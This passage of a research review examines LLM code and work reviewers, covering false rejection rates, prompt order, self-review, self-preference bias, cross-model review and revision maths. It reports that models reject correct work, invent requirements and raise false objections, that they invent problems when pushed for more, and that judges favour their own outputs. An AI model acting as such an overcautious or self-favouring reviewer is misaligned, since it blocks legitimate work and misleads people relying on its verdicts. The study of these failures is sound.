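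Asking for an explanation did not affect every model this way. Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts barely changed, and Mistral Small became more lenient, accepting more than twice as many buggy programs. The full prompt had a more consistent effect on HumanEval, where all five models rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer buggy ones than with the bare question. One exception to this pattern was Llama on QuixBugs, a set of 40 algorithmic tasks, where it accepted 27.5% of buggy programs with the bare question, 5.0% with an explanation and 30.0% with the full prompt.

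### How much of the change is strictness?

Jin and Chen report error rates but not d′ or c, so the values that follow are the present author's own calculation from their figures. With the bare question, Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 97.56% of buggy HumanEval programs and rejected 26.2% of correct ones. The corresponding z values are 1.97 and −0.64, so

d′ = 1.97 + 0.64 ≈ 2.6 and c = −½ × (1.97 − 0.64) ≈ −0.67.

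With the full prompt it detected 99.39% and rejected 36.0% of correct programs, which gives z values of 2.51 and −0.36. Then

d′ = 2.51 + 0.36 ≈ 2.9 and c = −½ × (2.51 − 0.36) ≈ −1.07.

Discrimination and the threshold, c, both changed, and c changed more. The change in discrimination alone would have lowered false rejections from 26% to about 22%, while the change in threshold alone would have raised them to about 41%. They rose to 36%, so most of the effect came from the stricter threshold.

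Even the small gain in discrimination is doubtful. It depends on Claude accepting 1 buggy program instead of 4. If it had accepted 2, d′ would have been 2.6, the same as with the bare question. In their experiment on reducing false rejections, Jin and Chen report different figures for the same full prompt: 1.9% false acceptance and 46.0% false rejection. These put d′ at about 2.2, below the 2.6 for the bare question.

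The same calculation for the other models gives no sign that the full prompt made any of them better.

| Model | d′, bare question to full prompt | c, bare question to full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.6 → 2.9 | −0.67 → −1.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0 → 2.0 | −0.36 → −0.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.9 → 1.7 | −0.57 → −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 → 0.5 | −0.57 → −1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 2.6 → 2.1 | −0.65 → −1.68 |

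Because z(100%) is infinite, the GPT-4o row uses the standard correction of adding half a case to each count, so its d′ under the full prompt is only approximate. The other changes in d′ are small enough to be noise, but the changes in c are all in the same direction.

### What the false objections claimed

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that a model gave for rejecting correct code and found that few were about trivia such as style or speed. In 48.2% of cases, the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the requirement.

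These objections are hard to dismiss at a glance because they sound like real bug reports, but most would be easy to test. If a critic labels an algorithm wrong, a developer can prompt it for a test input and the expected output, then run the program on that input.

Jin and Chen automated a version of this check. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, their filter ran both programs on the task's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed a test, the filter overturned the rejection. For Claude on HumanEval, false rejections fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while false acceptances rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%. By my calculation, d′ rose from about 2.2 to 3.2, so the filter made the verdicts better at separating correct programs from incorrect ones, not just more lenient.

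The filter used the results of running the code, which no change of wording could supply. The benchmark's tests also largely define which programs count as correct, so the filter was close to having the answer key. A team with incomplete tests would probably benefit less from such a filter, and false acceptances rose for four of the five models on QuixBugs, where the tests are less thorough.

### Over-rejection in newer models

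The models in Jin and Chen's experiments are now old. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports a similar test, run in November 2026 on 12 models, including recent ones, using hardware designs instead of Python. The benchmark contains 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. In each pair, one module passes a simulation test and the other fails it. The bugs in 97 pairs are mistakes made by code-writing models, and engineers planted the bugs in the other 17. The reviewing model saw the specification and one module, and could not run anything.

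The 12 models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for 30 of the missed bugs, and the other eleven models together made nearly ten false rejections for every bug they missed. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of correct modules. The prompt forbade fixes, so a request for repairs can't be the only cause of over-rejection. It also warned against assuming that valid syntax means correct behaviour, which may have pushed the models towards rejection.

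The best models largely avoided the problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of correct modules and missed 3.5% of bugs, for an accuracy of 97.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 5.3% and missed 0.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs but rejected 13.2% of correct modules, so it seems to have used a stricter threshold. Size and recency did not reliably predict performance. GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of correct modules and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4%, both far more than the smaller Haiku. Turning on Haiku's extended thinking did not change its accuracy.

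The false objections to Verilog code resembled those to Python code. Models invented requirements about timing or resets and misapplied the rules of the language. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected one correct multiplier, claiming that a shift would cut a result to four bits, when Verilog's rules extend it to the eight bits of its destination. All 12 models raised the same objection to one module labeled correct, and they were apparently right, because the reference design contradicted its own specification. So a few false rejections in any benchmark may be mistakes in the answer key.

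Mahmud also found six supposedly buggy modules that failed only because of how the simulator handled timing or starting values. Counting them would have doubled the missed bugs from 59 to 118, so the main results exclude them.

Planted bugs can make critics look better than they are. On 42 designs, Mahmud compared real bugs with artificial ones made by changing a single operation, such as swapping an operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%), while false rejections stayed at about 21–22%. A swapped operator may stand out in otherwise sensible code, whereas a code-writing model writes the surrounding code to fit its mistake. Much of Jin and Chen's test material also consists of planted bugs, so their low false acceptance rates may be too optimistic.

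### Reasoning before the verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. In 15 responses, a model gave a verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. For example, Gemma 4 called one module correct and then wrote "The implementation is buggy." When the prompt asked the model to trace the circuit step by step and give its reason before the verdict, the final verdict was right in all 15 cases.

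That prompt contained two changes, so Mahmud tested each separately on the three models that had gained the most: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| | Verdict first | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
| **Short reason** | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| **Step-by-step tracing** | 72.2% | 86.7% |

Changing the order alone raised accuracy by about 8 points, and asking for tracing before the verdict added another 5. Asking for tracing after the verdict produced much longer answers but no gain, which makes sense because the model had already given its verdict. The extra text seems to help only if the model can use it to reach the verdict.

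Accuracy can rise because a model judges better or merely because it becomes less strict. By this report's calculation, Gemma 4 clearly became better. Its d′ rose from 2.1 to 2.8, and it made 26 fewer false rejections without missing any more bugs overall. GPT-4.1's d′ rose only from 1.9 to 2.2, while its c moved from −1.16 to −0.24. GPT-4.1 mini's d′ rose from 1.85 to 1.98, and its c moved from −1.01 to −0.09. Most of the two GPT models' gain in accuracy came from relaxing a threshold that had been much too strict.

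Under the new prompt, which relaxed the threshold, GPT-4.1 falsely rejected 45 fewer modules but missed 8 more bugs, and GPT-4.1 mini falsely rejected 40 fewer but missed 13 more. With equal numbers of sound and faulty modules, the change is worthwhile for GPT-4.1 mini only if a missed bug does less than about three times as much harm as a false rejection. A missed bug in a chip could easily do more harm than that if no later test caught it. The case for the new prompt is stronger if most modules are sound.

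Models that were already accurate or reasoned at length gained little. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 96.9% to 98.2%, the best result in the study, while Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed at 97.4% and gpt-oss-120b fell by about a point. Mahmud also tried sampling five answers and taking a majority vote on three models, but it helped none of them. They gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of modules, so most of their mistakes were consistent and a vote could not remove them.

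### Does the order explain Jin and Chen's result?

All three prompts in Jin and Chen's 2026 experiments put the verdict first. This may help explain why asking for explanations did so little good, though the experiments did not test the reverse order. A language model writes text in order, so unless it reasons privately beforehand, an explanation written after the verdict cannot influence the verdict. GPT-4o must therefore have rejected more programs because the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, not because of anything it found while writing them.

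The order can't explain why false rejections rose, since it was the same in every prompt. One possible cause is that the full prompt includes instructions for what to do after a "No" but not after a "Yes", which could suggest that "No" is the expected answer. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their prompts may have implied different standards of review.

Mahmud's results fit this division. Adding a request for tracing after the verdict changed the false rejection rate by −4 to +5 points, whereas GPT-4o's rate rose 32 points when Jin and Chen asked for an explanation. So writing more after the verdict probably isn't what made GPT-4o stricter. The comparison is imperfect because Mahmud's shortest prompt already asked for a reason, and nobody tested Mahmud's three models with a bare yes-or-no question.

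In 61 responses, GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, and 93% of these were rejections followed by reasons to accept the code. Reasoning before giving a verdict might have prevented some of those rejections. But GPT-4o made more than a thousand false rejections under the two longer prompts, and in the great majority of them the explanation supported the verdict.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), an earlier paper by the same pair, tests this more directly. It tried two prompts that had the model analyse the program before giving a verdict. With the first, the model summarised what the program should do, described what it did, and compared the two. GPT-4o then accepted 85.4% of correct HumanEval programs, up from 52.4% with a bare question. With the second, the model listed the requirements and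 checked each one. This raised acceptance to 72.0% on HumanEval but lowered it from 63.7% to 48.3% on MBPP.

These results can't show that the model became better at reviewing, because the 2025 experiments included no buggy programs. A prompt that made GPT-4o approve everything would have scored 100%. The underlying rates are also unstable. When asked the bare question, GPT-4o falsely rejected 47.6% of HumanEval programs in 2025 and 26.2% in 2026, under the same model name. Small differences in wording or an updated model could explain the gap. Both papers found that longer verdict-first prompts made GPT-4o reject more correct programs, and the direction of that effect is more trustworthy than any single rate.

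### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

A critic that rejects nearly everything will catch most bugs, but sometimes for unrelated reasons, so Mahmud audited all 1,309 correct rejections of buggy modules. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each explanation identified the real defect, Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements, and a human checked every explanation labelled false.

The explanation was right in 94% of cases, and in every case for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4.1, which rejected more than half of all correct modules, gave a false reason for 9 of its 112 detections. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module whose reset was wrong, but their explanations identified legal syntax as the error and didn't mention the reset.

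The judges were imperfect too, and each rated explanations from its own company's models more favourably. The human check confirmed 48 of the judges' 50 "false" labels, so probably few of the failures the audit reported were mistakes by the judges.

Jin and Chen found a wider gap in Python, using GPT-4o as the judge. When models correctly rejected a buggy program under the full prompt, their explanations matched the recorded symptom more than 90% of the time. Matching the symptom is easy, since it is often just "incorrect output". The explanations named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and task set. Asking for an explanation is still useful because it gives a person something to check, even if it does not make the verdict more accurate.

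### Harsh and adversarial wording

None of these experiments tests the simplest form of adversarial critique prompting, replacing "assess this" with "attack this". A fair test would use the same model on the same work, give it the same amount of reasoning, and change only the stance. Very few published experiments come close, and even those omit something important.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a judge to score explanations written by four models. It rated them from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as coherence and factuality. With the plain prompt, scores were mostly above 4. Overton then added three lines telling the judge to be "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator" and to review its answers for harshness. Scores fell and spread out more, which Overton saw as an improvement because the judge drew sharper distinctions.

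The wider spread may not reflect differences in quality. There was no answer key, but Overton had chosen Command A as the best of the four models at the underlying task and had deliberately included a weak one, Gemma 3. Averaged over the nine criteria, the gap between them grew only from about 0.02 to 0.04 points. The largest change was in the scores gpt-oss-120b gave its own explanations, which fell sharply, most of all for coherence (from 4.86 to 3.63). It dropped from second place to last, below Gemma 3. The plain prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, so the experiment compared a critical prompt with a more critical one.

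In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that all five code reviewers caught more faulty code in an adversarial role than in a neutral one. However, the adversarial prompt also required them to name a specific class of weakness, and the paper reports on false alarms for only one reviewer.

Even small wording changes that should make no difference can alter a verdict. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models the same question in positive and negated form, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. The most consistent models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, gave contradictory answers in about 6% of cases, and some of the smallest models did so more than half the time. Llama models leaned towards "yes" and OpenAI's towards "no". Asking "Is this wrong?" instead of "Is this right?" could therefore make one model slightly stricter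 and another slightly more lenient, even if the prompt isn't meant to be adversarial.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two neutral prompts with the same meaning. One addressed "an impartial judge", and the other addressed "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and gave step-by-step instructions. On some of the ten questions, the answer a judge preferred in most of its 20 trials changed with the prompt. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, an experiment that compares one neutral prompt with one adversarial prompt can't show whether the adversarial stance mattered or whether any rewording would have had a similar effect.

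Giving a model an adversarial role also doesn't guarantee scepticism. *Refute-or-Promote* describes how more than 80 agents, some assigned to refute the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw that did not exist. A single practical test disproved it. More aggressive instructions would have been a poor substitute for the test, because the agents were missing a fact about how the software behaved.

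A proper test of adversarial wording would use several phrasings of each stance, include sound and faulty work in known proportions, and keep the reasoning and verdict in the same order throughout. It would also need more examples than most of these experiments had. With HumanEval's 164 pairs, one buggy program was enough to erase Claude's apparent gain in discrimination.

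## Whether a model should review its own work

Suppose the assistant that wrote the bakery's December plan has to check it. If it doesn't have the information that December sales rise every year, it will miss the problem again. Even with that information, it may approve the plan because its earlier explanation that November is the closest comparable month is still in the conversation. It may also rate the plan highly because the plan resembles what it would write.

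These causes call for different remedies. A fresh conversation removes the earlier explanation but leaves the gap in knowledge. A different model may have the missing information about December, and it isn't biased toward the first model's style. Hiding information from the reviewer, such as who wrote the plan or what the owner requested, removes cues that could sway the verdict, but a reviewer without the request can't detect that the plan leaves out half of it. Someone who pastes the plan into a rival company's chatbot applies all three remedies at once, so if the review improves, it's unclear which one helped.

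### Self-correction before reasoning models

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the classic evidence against self-review. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its context. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on the same problems, but on commonsense questions it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

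Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because right answers were never revised. Without it, the model turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning. They also found that part of Self-Refine's success came from a weak first prompt. On one of its writing tasks, a prompt that stated the requirements in full produced first drafts scoring 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

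A falling score can't show whether a model lacked the knowledge to fix an error or had it and didn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed to correct it.

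Tests with planted errors probably overstate how much the conversation matters, since many of those errors are mistakes the model would never make. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. A fresh conversation would help with the errors they caught, but many of the rest may reflect things the model doesn't know.

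### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have little or no blind spot on Tsui's test. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a blind spot of 69% on the GSM8K errors. After further training on reasoning examples, it was −3%, meaning the model recovered slightly more often from its own errors than from the user's. Tsui attributes this to the training data. Ordinary example answers rarely contain a correction, whereas the typical examples in two large reasoning collections contained 30 and 170 words, respectively, such as "Wait" or "However".

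Training in long reasoning may strengthen an existing ability to correct errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that models without this training also corrected errors planted in their reasoning.

A model that checks itself while solving a problem leaves less for a separate self-review to find. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The newer models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers and gained the most from checking answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. This makes sense if the errors that survive the first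 check are mostly ones the model can't detect.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated their own wrong code patches higher in the conversation where they wrote them than in a new one. More reasoning did not reliably remove the effect.

### Self-critique inside reasoning models

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, supports the distinction between errors a model can recognise and errors it can't. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. The three DeepSeek models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of the GSM8K problems. In another 55–78%, the visible reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. On one problem,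 the reasoning ended at $20 but the model correctly answered $18.

Neither memorised answers nor the models ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again seems to fully explain the silent recovery. It persisted on newly written problems and when the researchers hid the question.

Silent recovery almost disappeared when the mistakes were the models' own. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did best, recovering on 1.9% of ordinary GSM8K problems. Its reasoning was wrong on only 17.5% of the problems, so it recovered from about one in nine wrong chains of reasoning, which is still far below the rate for planted errors. A model that can correctly add 3 and 4 has a basis for correcting a planted error in that sum, but it may have none for correcting its own misinterpretation of a problem.

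The researchers then subtracted the models' average internal activity in ordinary runs from their activity in runs with silent recovery. The difference, which they call a critique vector, is most closely associated with words such as "Wait", "Nope" and "However". Adding it to a model's activity raised detection of faulty reasoning steps by about 5% on one benchmark, and subtracting it lowered detection. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added and fell to just over 50% with it subtracted.

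Adding the vector sometimes made Qwen3-4B reject correct steps too, so part of the effect may come from a stricter threshold for accepting steps. Gains on ordinary problems were modest. The largest DeepSeek model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, which is one extra problem out of 30.

Tsui found a different internal direction in two small models, one that tracks whether text came from the user or the model. Shifting a model's activity towards "user" made it correct more of its own errors. The word "Wait" barely moved the model along this direction, so self-correction seems to depend on at least two mechanisms.

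### Do models prefer their own work?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare news summaries without saying who wrote them. The models tended to prefer their own summaries. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries strengthened this preference roughly in proportion to the gain in recognition, which suggests that recognition contributes to it. But the models were unreliable judges. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time.

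Current models show a similar bias towards their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unsigned answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight models favoured themselves. Because the measure compares rankings of the same answer, a model can't appear biased just by writing well.

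However, the comparison does not remove the effect of shared opinions. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. The knowledge gap may therefore explain some of the measured preference.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored the selections. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the judges no longer preferred their own selections. Adding labels brought back a bias, with judges scoring a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own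 selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

Some reported self-preference also comes from judges guessing on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Such guessing accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reproductions of four earlier papers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that capable models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference occurs mostly on problems the judge itself gets wrong, and long reasoning before the verdict makes it less common.

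Hiding the author is therefore a cheap precaution, but it does little about a mistaken belief that the author and the judge share.

### Song's comparison of reviewers

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares the three remedies most directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each. Song ran 90 sessions for each of ten review conditions, and later excluded 30 sessions of doubtful origin and 14 that failed.

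The table shows session averages for the share of planted errors found, precision, and F1, a score that combines the first two and is high only when both are high.

| Reviewer | What it saw | Errors found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, second review | Original conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
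| Opus 4.6, fresh | Request and work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh | Work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
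| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

In the corrected version of Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), review in a fresh conversation raised F1 by only 1.5 points over self-review in the original one, which is not statistically significant. The fresh reviewer also saw less information, so even this small difference can't be attributed to the new conversation alone. The first version reported a significant advantage, but Song traced that result to the first of three runs and withdrew the claim. A second review in the original conversation did worse than one fresh review, and this was the only same-model result that clearly held up.

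Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work, despite being a different model. Gemini had the highest precision in the table but missed at least three-quarters of the planted errors.

Withholding the request changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Flash. Song did not test these differences for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. The evidence that less information helps is therefore weak.

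The clearest benefit came from combining reviews from different models. One fresh Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review, each based only on the work, together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Opus reviews found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points).

GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer of this material, which could explain that result even if independent reviewers don't catch more. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews combined. A fairer test compares the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where no session failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 points has a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the data are consistent with either a useful gain from mixing models or no gain.

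Opus wrote all the documents, so the strongest reviewer, GPT-5.4, was also always a different model from the author. Separating the effects of independence and capability would require GPT-5.4 to write some of the documents as well. If its advantage over Opus as a reviewer shrank on its own work, independence would matter, but if the advantage stayed the same, capability would be the better explanation.

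Another limitation is that Opus planted the errors on purpose, so it presumably knew they were wrong. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mistakes Opus makes out of ignorance, where a different model should help most.

The comparisons between reviewers are more informative than the absolute scores, which also depend on how objections are counted. A program matched each objection to the planted errors, so it counted a correct objection to any other fault as false. Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) used the same 30 pieces with an improved matching program and reported an F1 of 37.6% for a single fresh review, instead of 28.6%.

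That earlier study also found that asking for a second review increased false objections. After one fresh review, the reviewer asked questions, received answers and reviewed the work again. The share of errors found rose from 53% to 61%, but false objections rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per piece. Each additional planted error found came with about eight additional false objections. Song suggests that a reviewer asked for new problems invents some once the easy ones are gone. Two separate fresh reviews produced even more false objections, 9.7 per piece. The figures of 56.7% and 42.7% count only the errors found, so they don't account for false objections.

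### When a second reviewer adds coverage

Jaccard overlap measures how similar two lists of errors are. It is the number of errors on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose two reviewers check the bakery plan:

- Reviewer A finds the December rise, the missing cost of the discount, an arithmetic slip and the lack of an end date.
- Reviewer B finds the arithmetic slip and an unclear sales target.

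Reviewers A and B find five distinct errors between them, and both find one of the five, so the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. Reviewer B adds one error to A's list.

Low overlap does not by itself make a second reviewer useful. A reviewer who found all four of A's errors and four more would have an overlap of 4/8, or 50%, and would add four. What matters is how many real errors the second reviewer finds that the other missed, which depends on both the overlap and the length of the lists. If two reviewers find *a* and *b* errors and their overlap is *J*, together they find

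(*a* + *b*) / (1 + *J*).

In Song's main comparison, the fresh Opus review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The overlap was 35/85, or 41.2%, and the formula gives 120/1.412, or 85 distinct errors. Fresh Opus sessions overlapped with each other by 52.2% on average. At that rate of overlap, Opus and GPT-5.4 would have found about 79 errors between them. By this rough calculation, about 15 of the mixed pair's 21 extra errors came from GPT-5.4's longer list, and only about 6 came from GPT-5.4 missing different errors than Opus did.

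The error lists Opus produced in the original conversation and in fresh ones overlapped by 59.9%, so a new conversation did not noticeably change which errors it found. Using a different model changed the errors found more, especially outside code. On tutorials, all six cross-model conditions had a higher F1 than all four Opus conditions, while on programs the fresh Opus review did best. Different models also have gaps in their own knowledge. Song's keyword search attributed 187 false objections to the reviewer's training, and 136 of them claimed that features or tools Opus had mentioned did not exist.

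Even in the mixed pair, the reviewers' chances of finding an error were far from independent. If they had been, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. Some errors are hard for both models, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On the HELM leaderboard, which used questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models with different makers and designs. The best available second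 reviewer may therefore also be one of the most likely to share the first model's mistakes.

Shared mistakes distort a model's grading of other models. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, it overrated less accurate models, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

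These results come from multiple-choice tests, where one tempting option can mislead many models, so they may overstate how often reviewers make the same mistake in open-ended work. Even so, they show that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Mahmud similarly found no benefit from a vote among repeated answers by one model. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

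## From an objection to a corrected answer

Finding a fault in the bakery plan doesn't fix it. The reviser may ignore a correct objection, or replace the plan with one that is just as bad. If the objection is wrong, the reviser may spoil a sound plan. A critic's detection rate and false rejection rate therefore aren't enough to predict whether the final answer will be better than the first draft.

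### Accuracy after one round

Suppose a share *A*₀ of a generator's first answers are right. A critic accepts or rejects each answer, and the generator revises each rejected answer once. Accuracy after this round depends on four rates:

- *r* is the critic's detection rate.
- *g* is the chance that a rejected wrong answer becomes right (repair).
- *f* is the critic's false rejection rate.
- *h* is the chance that a rejected right answer becomes wrong (damage).

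Wrong answers make up 1 − *A*₀ of the total. The critic rejects a share *r* of them and the generator repairs a share *g* of those, so the round gains (1 − *A*₀)*rg*. By the same reasoning it loses *A*₀*fh*. The new accuracy is

*A*₁ = *A*₀ + (1 − *A*₀)*rg* − *A*₀*fh*.

A miscorrection, which turns one wrong answer into another, costs time but doesn't change accuracy.

The round helps when (1 − *A*₀)*rg* is greater than *A*₀*fh*, or equivalently when

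*A*₀ < *rg* / (*rg* + *fh*).

This is Lee's rule for "Are you sure?" with each of its two rates split into a factor that depends on the critic (*r* or *f*) and a factor that depends mostly on the reviser (*g* or *h*). *Correction and Corruption* (2026) recommends measuring the products, *rg* and *fh*, for any pipeline step that revises earlier work.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that a small damage rate can offset a much larger repair rate when the generator is strong. If 95% of first answers are right, a round that repairs 40% of the wrong ones gains only 2 percentage points. Damaging just over 2% of the right answers would cancel that gain.

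If the rates stayed constant, repeated rounds would move accuracy towards the break-even point, *rg* / (*rg* + *fh*), whether it started above or below it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this for a single question, assuming that the model sees only its latest answer. In practice the rates change, probably because the easiest errors are corrected first. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five passes and found almost no further gain after the first revision.

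### Three reviewers of the same answers

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) is a pilot study that reports every number needed for the formula. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then read the same solutions, and Gemini revised each one that a reviewer rejected.

The first reviewer was Gemini itself. It received only the problem and the end of the solution, so this was a fresh-context review as defined earlier, although Tanveer calls it self-review. The second reviewer was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The third was Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

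| | Gemini | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| … repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| … changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| … left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| … damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Final accuracy** | **58%** | **64%** | **52%** |

For the Gemini reviewer, *r* is 41/48, *g* is 9/41, *f* is 18/52 and *h* is 3/18, so

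*A*₁ = 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.854 × 0.220 − 0.52 × 0.346 × 0.167 ≈ 0.58.

For gpt-oss-20b the damage term is zero, and

*A*₁ = 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.5625 × 0.444 ≈ 0.64.

The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the 6-point gain with Gemini is not (p = 0.146). The difference between the two final scores is also not significant (p = 0.238), so the pilot doesn't establish that the cross-model reviewer led to better answers than the same-model one. The cross-model reviewer was clearly better at choosing what to reject, with a precision of 96% compared with 69% for Gemini.

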